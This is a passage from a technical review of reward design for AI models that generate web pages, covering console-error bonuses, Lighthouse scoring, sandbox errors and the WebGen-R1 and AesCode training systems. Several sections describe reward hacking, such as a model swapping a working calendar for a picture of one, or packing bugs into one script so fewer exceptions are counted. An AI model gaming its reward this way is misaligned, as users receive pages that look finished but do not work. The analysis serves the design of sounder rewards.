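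A screenshot would show a finished dashboard, and the log would probably be clean, since training on the wrong rows doesn't raise an error. Clicking wouldn't help much either, because the sliders move and the numbers update. A harness that only checks whether controls respond would pass the page. To catch the bug, it would have to compare the output with the right answer, just as the booking test checks for a price of €120.

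Between 35.5% and 81.9% of the interfaces that ran, depending on the model, got at least one part of the question wrong, such as the goal, the limits or the group of customers. The paper gives only this range, but the model at each end can be inferred from the number of working interfaces. Of the three totals, only Claude Sonnet 4.5's can produce 35.5% (44 of 124), and only GPT-4o's can produce 81.9% (68 of 83).

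If that is right, Claude produced 26 programs that didn't run, 44 that ran but answered the wrong question, and 80 that were correct. GPT-4o produced 67, 68 and 15 in the same categories.

An automated judge made these decisions from the code, and it agreed with people on 90% of 40 samples. The questions are a larger source of doubt. Two people independently wrote down how they interpreted each of the 405 questions in the full set, and at first they disagreed on 179. They resolved nearly all the disagreements by discussion, but an answer based on the rejected interpretation would still be marked wrong, even if a user might have accepted it.

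UI2App has a smaller example that doesn't depend on interpretation. In GPT-5.4's online shop, pressing "Add to Cart" raises the number on the cart icon to 1, but the cart page still shows an empty cart. The button changes a counter, and the cart page never reads the list of items. A probe that checks for any change after the click would pass this button. Screenshots of the icon and the cart page would reveal the contradiction, but the log probably wouldn't, because the code runs without errors.

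### How much the logs would have exposed

The table sorts these failures by whether a harness could detect them from the first screenshot, only from the browser's log, or from neither. A blank React page is "visible", faults like those in versions B and E are "log only", and faults like those in D and F are "neither". Apart from the ReferenceError, all the log entries are inferences.

| Failure | First screenshot | Browser log | Class |
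|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import in the UI2App marketplace | No meaningful content | ReferenceError | Visible |
| Blank pages in the study by Wu and colleagues | Blank | Often an exception | Visible |
| What-if programs that don't run | No working interface | Unknown, since the error may stay in Python | Visible |
| UI2App editor, quiz button and music pads | Good | Empty | Neither |
| UI2App cart that stays empty | Good | Empty | Neither |
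| What-if dashboards with the wrong analysis | Good | Empty | Neither |
| Unresponsive controls in VISTA | Mostly good | Unknown | Log only or neither |
| Missing elements or selectors | Varies | Unknown | Any of the three |

No failure in the table is a confirmed case of "log only", the class in which a log adds the most to a screenshot. This doesn't show that such failures are rare, because the researchers weren't studying the console. Chen and colleagues also picked their examples to show behavior that models had left out, which favors buttons with no code behind them. VISTA's probe would give the same result for a button whose handler throws an exception as for one with no handler.

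The what-if study gives a rough upper limit on the failures that browser logs could expose in one kind of application. If every program that failed to run had logged an error, and none of the wrong analyses had, the log would have exposed 26 of Claude's 70 failures and 67 of GPT-4o's 135, based on the counts above. A screenshot would also have caught all of these. Dashboards that depend on statistical choices are probably an unfavorable case for logs, since so much can go wrong without any code failing.

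None of these papers measures how often a broken page logs an error, which is the number that would be most useful for designing rewards. Guo and colleagues could measure it with little extra work. Their web harness already runs on Playwright and tries one control at a time, so it could record any exception or failed request that follows each click. It would also have to record these for controls that work, because an error that appears just as often after successful clicks is weak evidence that the page is broken.

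## Errors, warnings and load times on working websites

The audits of generated applications didn't count errors on working pages, but other studies have counted them on websites people use every day. In 2020, nearly half of those sites logged an error while loading.

### How common errors are on live sites

In *JavaScript Errors in the Wild*, Ocariza, Pattabiraman and Zorn (2011) tested 50 of the 100 most visited websites. They recorded 15 ordinary tasks for each site, such as opening a page or running a search, and replayed them nine times in Firefox, three times at each of three speeds. Every site except Google logged at least one JavaScript error. The average was 3.88 distinct errors per site, and CNET had the most, with 16.

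Of the 194 distinct errors, 101 were "permission denied" errors, which occur when code from one site tries to access a page from another. Advertisements caused most of these by trying to read the address of the page that contained them. Another 55 errors came from code using an undefined name, 18 from code trying to use an empty value, and 8 from syntax errors. The remaining 12 fit none of these categories.

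Few generated pages carry advertisements, so the permission errors are mostly irrelevant to them. But even excluding those errors, 39 of the 50 sites had at least one error, according to the study's site-by-site counts.

Some of the errors came from plain mistakes. On Yahoo, a mistyped element name produced the same kind of null error as in the tip calculator. On one ifeng.com page, an error replaced the header and navigation with a warning. The researchers didn't study how many of the 194 errors affected visitors, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

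A much larger count comes from HTTP Archive, a project that regularly loads millions of popular sites and runs Lighthouse, Google's free tool for auditing web pages, on them. TuneTheWeb's *What do Lighthouse Scores look like across the web?* gives the results for about 6.8 million mobile sites in September 2020. Of these, 46.6%, or about 3.1 million, failed the console-error audit.

That rate is lower than 49 in 50, even though Lighthouse also counts failed downloads. It is probably lower mainly because Lighthouse only loads a page, while Ocariza and his colleagues carried out tasks that covered about 29 pages per site.

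Errors on live sites often look like the errors that break generated pages. *What causes TypeError on live web sites?* draws on a 2020 crawl of the top million domains by CatchJS, which sells error monitoring. TypeErrors were the second most common kind of error, and almost all involved a value that was null or undefined, as in version E of the booking page. A harness therefore can't classify an error as harmless or serious by its type alone.

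Generated pages may well log fewer harmless errors than live sites. Ocariza and colleagues found more errors on sites that loaded material from more domains, with a rank correlation of about 0.40, and a generated page usually loads from only a few.

### How often a real bug logs an error

In *A Study of Causes and Consequences of Client-Side JavaScript Bugs*, Ocariza, Bajaj and colleagues (2016) read 502 reports of fixed bugs and checked whether each bug had produced an error. The reports came from 15 web applications, including WordPress and Drupal, and four JavaScript libraries, including jQuery.

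Of the 502 bugs, 284 (57%) threw an exception and 218 (43%) gave wrong output without an error message. Even a harness that triggered every bug would have found nothing in the log for those 218.

About 68% of the bugs involved the DOM. In these, the code gave the browser a wrong value when finding or changing an element, such as an id that no element had. Of the DOM bugs, 43% threw an exception, compared with 86% of the others. Most of the JavaScript in a simple generated page finds or changes elements, so 43% may be the better estimate of how many bugs in such pages throw an exception.

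The researchers also rated the harm each bug did:

| Effect | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Cosmetic, such as a table out of place | 53 |
| Minor loss of function | 123 |
| Some loss of function | 232 |
| Major loss of function | 60 |
| Crash, lost data or security problem | 34 |

Nearly 90% of the bugs therefore left users without some function. One stopped people from logging in to Drupal, and another made the email program Roundcube send an empty message and lose what the user had written. The paper doesn't report how many bugs at each level threw an exception, so it can't show whether serious bugs are more likely than minor ones to appear in logs.

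The 57% could be too high or too low for bugs in general. An exception helps a developer find the faulty line, so bugs that throw one may be more likely to get fixed and enter the sample. But developers also see exceptions in their own consoles and fix many before anyone files a report.

The share of bugs that threw an exception fell between 2004 and 2014, and Ocariza and colleagues think better debugging tools may be part of the reason. Training that penalizes logged errors could have a similar effect, leaving a larger share of faults that log no error.

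The 57% error rate for broken pages and the 47% rate for working pages aren't directly comparable. The first counts exceptions at the moment a bug occurs, while the second also includes failed downloads and covers some sites that surely had real faults. Taken at face value, the two rates would make an error only about 1.2 times as common on a broken page as on a working one. An exception from the page's own code just after a click on "Book" is much stronger evidence of a fault than an error at some point during loading.

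### How Lighthouse treats errors and deprecation warnings

The console-error audit checks for error-level messages while the page loads. It flags every browser error in the console, according to Chrome for Developers' *Browser errors were logged to the console*. Wilton's *Fix Console Errors for Better Best Practices Score* lists exceptions, failed requests and violations of the page's security policy among the causes. Errors from other companies' analytics scripts, widgets and advertisements also count against the page.

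In the 2020 version that TuneTheWeb describes, the audit was one of 14 with equal weight in a "best practices" score. A page that failed it lost about 7 points out of 100, whether it logged one error or fifty. Of the six booking pages, only C and E would have failed, and they would have lost the same number of points, although C was missing only its visitor counter and E's menu and calendar didn't work.

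A failed tracker like C's rarely matters to a visitor. Rollbar, another company that sells error monitoring, found several errors on most of the sites it checked for *Errors on the world’s top 100 websites and how to avoid them*. It lists inaccurate tracking data as a possible consequence, but that affects the site's owner. A visual judge would be right to score C and the working page equally.

Google's Chrome for Developers suggests that programmers use a `try...catch` statement for an error they can't fix, to show that they know about it and to handle it more gracefully. Version D uses the same statement with an empty `catch` block, so it passes the audit without handling the error. Wilton warns against empty `catch` blocks because they hide the problem.

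Only 3.5% of sites failed Lighthouse's separate audit for deprecated features in 2020. Failing it lowered a site's score by 7 points, the same as a console error, although a warning about future breakage is very weak evidence that the page is broken today.

A deprecation warning matters for a page that someone plans to keep online for years, but it can make rewards inconsistent in training. If the harness switches to a newer version of Chrome that deprecates a feature, pages that use the feature start logging warnings. A reward that penalizes warnings then drops, even though neither the code nor what the user sees has changed.

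### How Lighthouse turns timings into a score

Lighthouse's performance score has nothing to do with console errors. It combines several measurements of how the page loads, after converting each one to a score between 0 and 1. As TuneTheWeb explains, the conversion uses a log-normal curve based on data from real sites. Two points fix the curve, a time m that earns 0.5 and a shorter time g that earns 0.9:

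score = Φ(1.28 × ln(m / t) / ln(m / g))

Here t is the page's time, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For largest contentful paint on a phone, m is 4 seconds and g is 2.5 seconds. A page that takes 3 seconds scores 0.78, and one that takes 5 seconds scores 0.27. Slowing from 1 second to 2 lowers the score by only 0.03, because the curve is nearly flat for fast pages.

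The performance score is the weighted average of these results. Suppose the HTML doesn't give the size of the booking page's photo, so the photo pushes the calendar down when it loads late. The table shows invented scores for the page and the weights from the 2020 version and from Lighthouse 10, which Google released in 2023.

| Measurement | Page's score | Lighthouse 6 weight | Lighthouse 10 weight |
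|---|---|---|---|
| First contentful paint (time until any content appears) | 0.95 | 15% | 10% |
| Speed index (how quickly the visible area fills in) | 0.90 | 15% | 10% |
| Largest contentful paint | 0.78 | 25% | 25% |
| Time to interactive (time until the page responds reliably) | 0.70 | 15% | Not used |
| Total blocking time (how long code delays the response to input) | 0.60 | 25% | 30% |
| Layout shift | 0.40 | 5% | 25% |

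With the newer weights, the calculation is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.66

so the page gets 66 out of 100. The older weights give it 75. Anyone who uses the score as a reward should keep the same version of Lighthouse throughout training, or the reward may change for reasons unrelated to the pages.

Version F has no scripts, so its buttons do not work, but it would probably score slightly higher than a working version with the same design because the browser has less to download and run.

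### Why timings depend on the test machine

Slow pages matter to users. HTTP Archive's *Performance* chapter, based on measurements from July 2025, rates a first contentful paint under 1.8 seconds as good and one over 3 seconds as poor. It also reports that only 48% of mobile sites and 56% of desktop sites were good for most visitors on three measures together: largest contentful paint within 2.5 seconds, response to input within 200 milliseconds, and a layout-shift score of at most 0.1. The rest still serve their visitors, so a slow timing is better evidence of a page's quality than of whether it works.

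The same website can have very different timings on different machines. In HTTP Archive's tests, the median total blocking time was 1,916 milliseconds on mobile, about 21 times the desktop median of 92 milliseconds. Most websites are in both groups. Some send phones different code, but much of the gap probably comes from the slower device that the mobile test imitates.

Test timings can also move in the opposite direction from what visitors experience. Between 2024 and 2025, the median mobile blocking time in the tests rose by 58%, but the share of mobile sites that responded quickly for real visitors also rose, from 74% to 77%. HTTP Archive suggests that people's phones became faster while the simulated phone in the tests stayed the same.

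Load times vary more on a training cluster, where dozens of browsers may share one machine's processor and memory. A page's script may have to wait while other pages load, so its measured time depends partly on how much processor time and memory the other pages use.

GRPO can turn a small delay of this kind into a large penalty. Suppose four equally good pages should all earn 0.80, but one loads slowly on a busy machine and gets 0.79. Its advantage is −1.73, and the others get about +0.58. These are the same advantages as in the tip calculator example, where the last page's reward was 0.4 lower, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale.

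A harness can reduce this noise by loading each page several times and using the median. If a busy machine pushes one run in five over a time limit, and the runs are independent, the median of five runs exceeds the limit about 6% of the time. Five runs in a row on the same crowded machine aren't independent, so it helps to spread them over time or over several machines. Repeated runs also multiply the computing needed to score each page.

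Throttling, or deliberately slowing the browser, standardizes network speed better than processor speed. A harness can give every page the same simulated connection, but Chrome's processor throttling slows the machine by a chosen factor, so a busy machine still produces slower results than an idle one.

Network throttling also reveals delays that local testing hides. A page loaded from the same machine gets its files almost instantly, so an 8-megabyte photo seems to add no delay. On a 10-megabit-per-second connection, the photo would take at least 6.4 seconds to arrive.

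A threshold is often the simplest way to keep small variations in load time from changing the reward. If every page whose largest content appears within 2.5 seconds earns full marks for speed, a slowdown from 1.0 to 1.3 seconds has no effect. Noise still affects pages close to the limit, but a harness can reduce that effect by lowering the marks gradually between 2.5 and 4 seconds.

### Errors that the sandbox causes

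Harnesses often run generated pages in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps untrusted code away from other systems. The sandbox may have no internet access, so a page that works for its user can fail there.

External fonts are a likely source of harmless errors. HTTP Archive's *2025 Web Almanac* (2025) found that about 88% of websites use web fonts and about 72% host fonts themselves. A model that returns a single HTML file can't easily include a font file, so it often links to an outside service. The sandbox blocks the request, and the browser logs a failure that wouldn't occur for a user with an internet connection.

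A blocked library does far more damage. If a page loads React from a public server, the sandbox blocks the download, the page's own script throws "React is not defined", and the window stays blank. The page looks broken in both the screenshot and the log, but it would work outside the sandbox. The training system AesCode leaves network errors out of its reward, which would exclude the failed download but not the exception it causes.

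A better solution is to keep copies of common fonts and libraries inside the sandbox and have the harness answer requests with them. This also helps to separate blocked files from files that don't exist. Models sometimes make up a library's address or version number, and without internet access, requests for real and made-up files fail in the same way. If the harness has no copy of a file, someone can check the address from a connected machine before counting the failure against the page.

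Other restrictions also produce errors. Chrome blocks JavaScript modules when a page is opened directly from disk, so the harness should serve the page from a local web server. A 3D page may fail on a machine without graphics hardware. Some sandboxes block `localStorage`, so even correct code that uses it throws an exception.

According to Wilton, Lighthouse's audit ignores `ERR_BLOCKED_BY_CLIENT` by default, an error that appears when an ad blocker in the test browser stops a request. Harness developers can find the errors to ignore in their own sandbox by loading a few pages that they know work. If those pages log an error in the sandbox but not in an ordinary browser, the sandbox is probably the cause.

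Counting every log line makes false alarms worse. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *TeleGen* that raw logs often contain duplicated messages and noise from frameworks. In the 2011 study by Ocariza and colleagues, one advertising error on CNN appeared 25, 20 and 16 times in three identical runs. They treated messages as the same error if their text, file and line number matched, and a harness can do the same.

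The harness can cause errors by clicking too quickly. In the same study, many errors that varied between the faster runs came from moving to a new page while the old page's code was still running. One CNN error appeared only at the fastest speed, in two of three runs. Of the 194 distinct errors, 162 still appeared in the slowest runs, which had an extra second between actions, so slowing the harness can avoid some false alarms and still catch most errors.

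## WebGen-R1: a reward point for an error-free run

WebGen-R1, a training system from April 2026, gives a small bonus to every website that runs without logging an error in the browser. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this reward wrote sites that almost always rendered without errors, but most of the functions people had asked for still didn't work.

### From request to reward

A typical request is for an online poker site with a game lobby, tables, chat, a record of past games and an azure background. The model must return the complete project in one response of at most 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words).

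Every project starts from the same React template, which fixes the folders, the configuration files and most of the libraries. The model must put all of its own styles in one CSS file and include in its response every file that the code imports. These rules should prevent some of the mistakes that stopped UI2App projects from building, such as package lists with versions that don't exist.

The harness then takes the project through five steps:

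1. It runs static checks, which inspect the files without executing them.
2. It builds the project.
3. It serves the site from a local address.
4. It opens the site in a headless browser, takes screenshots and collects runtime errors and console messages.
5. It sends the request and the screenshots to a visual judge.

The first two steps are gates, so a project that fails either one gets a reward of zero. For all other projects, the reward is

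R = s_vis + γ·s_func + λ·s_cot

Here s_vis is the visual judge's grade, from 0 to 5. s_func is 1 if the log contains no errors and 0 otherwise. s_cot is 1 if the response has the right format, with the model's reasoning in one marked section and the project in another. Both γ and λ are 0.1. A site can earn at most 5.2, so an error-free run is worth about 2% of the maximum.

GPT-4o is the visual judge. Its instructions cover rendering, relevance to the request, layout and modern design. They also cover whether elements such as search bars work, which a screenshot can't show.

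The base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, first learned to imitate 600 projects written by GPT-4.1. It then trained for 400 steps with GRPO, making 16 attempts at each request.

### What the error bit rewards

The six booking pages show how different faults affect this reward. Suppose the judge gives a 2 to version A, the plain one, and a 4 to the other five. Suppose also that every response has the right format and that the harness counts every error-level console entry. WebGen-R1's harness doesn't click on anything during training.

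| Version | Works for the guest? | Visual grade | Error bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| B | No, "Book" fails | 4 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| C | Yes | 4 | 0 | 4.1 |
| D | No, "Book" fails | 4 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| E | Partly, menu and calendar are dead | 4 | 0 | 4.1 |
| F | No, nothing works | 4 | 0.1 | 4.2 |

The three pages that can't take a booking get the highest rewards. B still gets the error-free bonus because its error appears only when someone presses "Book". C and E each lose 0.1, and they would also lose equal points in Lighthouse's audit.

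If E were a React page that went blank, the judge's grade would drop to 0 and the reward to 0.1, with 4 points of the loss coming from the grade and 0.1 from the log. So the bit makes a real difference only when an error leaves the page looking good, which is also when a screenshot is least useful.

Errors after the first don't lower the reward any further. Two attempts with the same grade earn the same reward even if one logs five errors and the other logs one. Training therefore gives no credit for reducing five errors to one. AesCode, by contrast, uses a penalty that grows with each uncaught error.

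Any feature that adds more than 0.1 to the grade also increases the total reward, even if the feature breaks. Suppose an animated map of the hotel's surroundings raises the grade from 3 to 4 but throws an exception during loading. The page gains 1 point for the higher grade and loses 0.1 for the error. If the judge gives only whole-number grades, a map that always fails still increases the average reward when it has more than a one-in-ten chance of raising the grade by a point.

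*WebVibe* (2026) uses a much stricter rule. A runtime error when React first renders the page sets the whole reward to zero, so the page with the broken map would get no reward. If the page renders without an error, half of its reward comes from scripted checks of links and controls, and half from visual similarity to the intended design.

### How GRPO changes the size of the bonus

The bonus is always 0.1, but its effect on training depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose four attempts get grades of 3, 4, 4 and 5, all with the right format and no errors. The best-looking one has an advantage of +1.41. If it logs an error, its advantage falls only to +1.38, while the two clean pages with a grade of 4 get +0.04 each, so training still strongly favors the page with the error.

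If all four attempts get a 4 and one logs an error, that error alone decides the result, just as a 0.01 difference did for the slow page on a busy machine.

If two pages in a group have the same grade and format, the error-free page's advantage is higher by γ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With γ at 0.1, the difference is about 0.14 when σ is 0.7, and 2.3 when σ is 0.043, as in the second group. The bonus therefore matters most when the pages' other rewards are close. AesCode normalizes the parts of its reward separately, so the spread of visual grades has less influence on how much an error lowers a page's advantage.

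The bonus cancels out when every attempt in a group is clean or none is, so the bit can separate attempts only in a mixed group. If each of n attempts is clean with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

After the first stage of training, about 31% of the model's test sites rendered without errors. At that rate, 99.7% of groups of 16 attempts would include both clean attempts and ones with errors. At the final model's rate of about 96%, only 48% would. The real share is probably lower because requests differ in difficulty, and an easy request may produce 16 clean attempts nearly every time. The model therefore learns less from this reward point as its pages improve, even if many of their buttons still don't work.

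### What improved after training

The developers tested the model on *WebGen-Bench*, a benchmark whose requests people wrote with help from GPT-4o. It has 101 requests and 647 tests of what the finished sites should do. The developers report three main measures:

- The valid render ratio is the share of generated sites that render without execution errors. It rose from 30.56% to 95.89%.
- The functional success rate comes from WebVoyager, a browser agent that clicks buttons, fills in forms and moves between pages. It rose from 1.59% to 29.21%.
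- The aesthetic score is the visual judge's average grade. It rose from 2.73 to 3.94 out of 5, a relative increase of 44.32%.

Training rewarded the first and third of these almost directly, because the error bit requires something close to a valid render and GPT-4o graded appearance in both training and testing. WebGen-R1's aesthetic score was the highest of the 16 models compared, ahead of GPT-5's 3.34, but part of that lead may come from learning what GPT-4o rates highly.

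Three front-end developers independently rated 101 generated sites for functionality and visual appeal, and their combined ratings correlated fairly closely with the reward (0.762). Because the ratings combine function and appearance, this correlation can't show whether the reward tracks how well sites work or mostly how good they look.

The developers describe the functional success rate as the share of tasks that pass all their checks, but they also break it down by type of test, so it seems to count individual tests. The breakdown matters because some tests concern only appearance, such as one that checks whether a site has a honeydew background and dark olive green components.

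| Model | Valid renders | Overall functional rate | Functional tests | Data display tests | Design tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 7B | 30.56% | 1.59% | 0.00% | 3.57% | 0.00% |
| WebGen-R1, 7B | 95.89% | 29.21% | 15.90% | 30.43% | 54.92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.86% | 30.25% | 24.69% | 37.25% | 33.33% |
| GPT-5 | 90.43% | 46.53% | 36.93% | 53.14% | 62.73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.00% | 57.72% | 46.48% | 72.09% | 62.86% |

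WebGen-R1's pass rate on functional tests, which check what a site does, rose from 0% to 15.90%. This is a real improvement, but the overall rate of 29.21% makes it look almost twice as large. DeepSeek-R1 has nearly the same overall rate as WebGen-R1. It did much worse on design but passed more functional tests, even though fewer than half of its sites rendered without errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had fewer error-free renders than WebGen-R1, but its pass rate on the functional tests was nearly three times as high.

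### The gap between rendering and functioning

WebGen-R1's sites failed 70.79% of the tests, but only 4.11% of the sites had rendering errors. If every site has the same number of tests and sites with errors fail all of theirs, sites that rendered without an error account for 66.68 of the 70.79 percentage points, or 94% of the failures. Those sites would normally have earned the bonus already, so it added no reward for fixing their failures.

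The 95.89% may not cover all 101 requests, since 96 valid sites out of 101 would give 95.05% and 97 would give 96.04%. The published figure matches 70 out of 73. If the other 28 projects failed before reaching the browser, only 69% of all requests led to an error-free site. Even then, on the same assumptions, error-free sites would account for more than half of the failed tests.

The developers' examples of failed tests include two faults that a screenshot can't show. On a recruitment site, WebVoyager clicked the "About Us" link twice and the page didn't change. On a site for golf trips, the "Suppliers" link did nothing. The examples don't show whether these links resemble the buttons in version F or the "Book" button in version B.

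More recent models have a similar gap. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang et al., 2026) tested several of them on *WebGen-Bench* with a different coding framework. GPT-6 Astra's sites failed to start in only 1.4% of the tests, but they started and then failed the test in another 49.5%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 1.2% and 35.5%. Some of these failures might have appeared in a log, since a site that starts can still log errors. But either model would learn almost nothing from a reward for getting the site to start.

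The same study trained a 9-billion-parameter model in several ways and scored each version on tests, with half credit for a partly successful test. One version's sites never failed to start, and it scored 26.7%. Another version's sites failed to start in 5.6% of the tests, but it scored 38.9%. Anyone choosing between the two by how reliably their sites started would have picked the lower-scoring one.

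### How much the error bonus contributed

The developers trained models with every combination of γ and λ from the values 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Setting γ to 0 removes the error bit from the reward. They chose 0.1 for both, which performed best overall, so a small bonus for clean logs seems to have worked better than none.

The discussion in WebGen-R1 describes the trends but doesn't give the gain from a bonus of 0.1 over a bonus of 0. The difference would have to be fairly large to be convincing. If the results for 101 sites were independent, a success rate near 29% would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The benchmark's 647 tests reduce that uncertainty somewhat, but tests on the same site often pass or fail together.

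Smaller values of γ generally improved appearance and produced more valid renders, and they often improved function too. Large values tended to lower the functional success rate when λ was small, though the rate recovered slightly as λ increased. The developers conclude that putting too much weight on the yes-or-no rewards hurts appearance, while visual rewards alone may not constrain the code's logic enough.

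A larger reward for avoiding errors produced sites that worked less well, possibly because writing less code is the easiest way to avoid errors. At γ = 1, an error-free run is worth as much as a whole visual grade, so a model could increase its reward by replacing a calendar that sometimes fails with a picture of a calendar. The developers don't report that their models did this, but they say balanced weights should reduce the risk of reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

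The increase in valid renders doesn't isolate the error bonus either. Even with γ at 0, a project that fails to build gets nothing, and a blank page gets a visual grade of 0. Both rules push the model toward sites that render. Another experiment, which left out one or both stages of training, suggests that the starting model matters as well:

| Training | Valid renders | Functional success rate |
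|---|---|---|
| None | 30.56% | 1.59% |
| GPT-4.1's examples only | 30.69% | 20.08% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26.82% | 18.23% |
| Both | 95.89% | 29.21% |

Reinforcement learning alone didn't increase valid renders. The examples alone barely changed them either, but increased the functional success rate more than twelvefold, so one measure can improve with little change in the other.

After training on the examples alone, the model passed 20.08% of the tests even though only 30.69% of its sites rendered without errors. If the sites with errors failed every test, the clean ones must have passed about 65% of theirs, compared with about 30% for the final model. The clean sites may have come mostly from easy requests. Many sites may also have logged an error and still worked in part, in which case useful pages missed the reward point.

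The developers also varied the number of attempts per request. As the number rose from 2 to 32, valid renders increased from 90.98% to 98.27% and functional success from 22.39% to 34.79%. They suggest that larger groups of attempts explore more varied solutions. Larger groups are also more likely to contain both clean and broken attempts, which the point for an error-free run can then separate. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

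### Why the harness didn't click

The developers say their pipeline avoids the prohibitive cost of having a browser agent explore each site during training. Their concern is reasonable given how many sites need scoring. If their batch size of 256 counts individual sites, the 400 training steps required scores for 102,400 sites.

In *InterWebCoder*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of three ways to compute the reward, all with the same 9-billion-parameter model. WebGen-Agent has a browser agent try out each site, while their own system runs a test script prepared in advance.

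| Method | Time to compute reward, per site | Total training time, per site | Tokens for outside models, per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGen-R1 | 92.40 seconds | 367.30 seconds | 6,684 |
| WebGen-Agent | 130.01 seconds | 392.01 seconds | 16,699 |
| Scripted tests | 2.08 seconds | 281.18 seconds | 0 |

The agent made training only about 7% slower than WebGen-R1's method, because writing the pages and updating the model took most of the time. But it used 2.5 times as many tokens, which would add about a billion over 102,400 sites. For a small research group, the token bill could be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

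In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues found a larger delay with a different agent, which averaged 16 steps per task and took 214 seconds to score each site, or 39.9% of the training time. Replacing those 214 seconds with WebGen-R1's 92 would cut the total from about 536 seconds per site to 415. By this rough comparison, the agent makes training about 29% longer, a substantial but hardly prohibitive increase.

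Unreliability may be a better reason to avoid agents. The agent in that experiment succeeded only 65.8% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that its feedback is unreliable. But some of those failures may have been the correct result, because the generated sites could have been broken. WebGen-R1's functional success rate has the same uncertainty, since an agent also ran those tests.

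Scripted tests are fast, but they depend on finding the right elements. Xiao and colleagues' scripts look for exact labels in the HTML, such as `follow-button`, so a working button with the wrong label would fail. Before fine-tuning, the model's pages contained only 6.89% of the required labels on average and passed 0.75% of the test steps. After fine-tuning on a mix of short and long tasks, its pages contained 85.80% of the labels.

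The researchers also trained their 9-billion-parameter model with WebGen-R1's recipe. Its score fell from 24.65 to 18.36 on IWR-Bench and from 35.56 to 24.70 on a second benchmark, Vision2Web. The researchers blame rewards that don't check what happens after each action, but the visual scores fell too, so missing interaction tests can't be the whole explanation. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system. Their task was to rebuild pages from screenshots, while WebGen-R1 was designed to write sites from text requests.

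A harness can also create interaction tests from a text request. *WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a grader that infers what a user should be able to do on the requested site, finds the necessary controls in the code and the running page, and gives credit only after it observes the expected change. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this reward reached a functional success rate of 52.01% on *WebGen-Bench*, 7.88 percentage points higher than with a matched reward based on appearance and a script.

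## AesCode: a penalty that grows with each uncaught error

WebGen-R1's bonus depends only on whether a page logs any error. *AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers a page's score for every uncaught exception, after filtering the log so that blocked downloads don't count. It also combines its rewards differently, which changes how much an error lowers the total reward.

### What AesCode writes and how it scores a page

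AesCode (October 2026) generates slides, posters and dashboards as HTML and CSS. Each request comes with a picture of a possible design, which an image generator made from the same request. The model should take the layout and style from the picture but the words and numbers from the request, because image generators often get text wrong.

The researchers trained two of Alibaba's vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Both first learned to imitate 3,000 pages by GPT-5.5. During reinforcement learning, they made eight attempts at each request, and the harness gave every attempt up to seven scores between 0 and 1:

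- **Execution:** whether the page renders, and how many uncaught exceptions it throws.
- **Text:** whether the required words appear, without overlapping or running off the page.
- **Boundary:** whether the content fits the page and the page has the right shape.
- **Table and chart:** whether the data match the request.
- **Layout:** whether blocks of text sit where they do in the picture.
- **Whitespace:** whether the full and empty areas match those in the picture.
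- **Visual rubric:** the share of about 14 yes-or-no questions about the screenshot that get the right answer, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

Programs compute the first six. The harness leaves out any score that doesn't apply, such as the table and chart score for a poster with neither.

### How the execution score works

The harness opens the page in Playwright and blocks requests to any address outside an approved list. It supplies placeholder images and the charting library ECharts from local copies. A blocked request adds no penalty by itself.

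Some faults set the execution score to zero. They include an empty HTML file, a fault that prevents rendering, a blank page and a rendering time of more than 15 seconds. For all other pages, the harness discards network errors and errors from its own instrumentation, then counts the uncaught exceptions that remain. If there are N of them,

execution score = exp(−0.4 × N)

| Uncaught exceptions | Execution score |
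|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.14 |

The harness keeps other warnings in its records but takes off no points for them.

Each uncaught error cuts the remaining score by about a third, so the first lowers it by 0.33 and the fifth by only 0.07. Reducing the errors from five to one raises the score from 0.14 to 0.67.

Of the six booking pages, only E would lose points, scoring 0.67. C would score 1 because the 404 for its visitor counter is a network error, which the penalty doesn't count. That is fairer than WebGen-R1's rule, which deducts the same amount from C and E. But B, D and F would also score 1, since none of the seven scores involves a click.

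N can undercount a page's bugs, because an exception stops the script it occurs in. If one script draws five charts and every chart has a bug, the browser reports only the first, and the page scores 0.67. If the model had put each chart in its own script element, the browser would report all five bugs and the page would score 0.14. The single-script page is no better and may well be worse, because a chart without a bug would also fail to appear if it came later in the script. The reward favors the single script, though nothing in the published results suggests that the models learned to exploit this.

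The test for blank pages can also miss broken pages. A page counts as blank if its grayscale variance is below 8 and less than 0.5% of its pixels are dark. On a white page of 1280 by 720 pixels, about 114 black pixels push the variance above 8, so a single short word is enough for the page to pass. A page that crashes and leaves only a black background also passes, because nearly all of its pixels are dark. That page should still do badly on the text score and the visual rubric.

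AesCode therefore has two levels of severity. A fault that blocks rendering gives zero and ends the checking, while an exception takes away part of one score. The web reward in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) assigns different scores to different kinds of complete failure: −5 if the model submits nothing, −4.5 if the build fails, −4 if the environment crashes and −3.5 if the page doesn't render. Unlike the all-or-nothing gate in *WebVibe*, this scale lets a model trained with GRPO learn from a group in which every attempt fails, as long as some get further than others.

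A growing penalty can also apply to visible faults. *CommerceVibe* (2026) describes training a model to write product advertisements as code, with a penalty that grows with the number of serious layout errors, such as overlapping text. Those errors don't appear in a console log, so the harness has to measure them on the rendered page.

### Why AesCode normalizes each score separately

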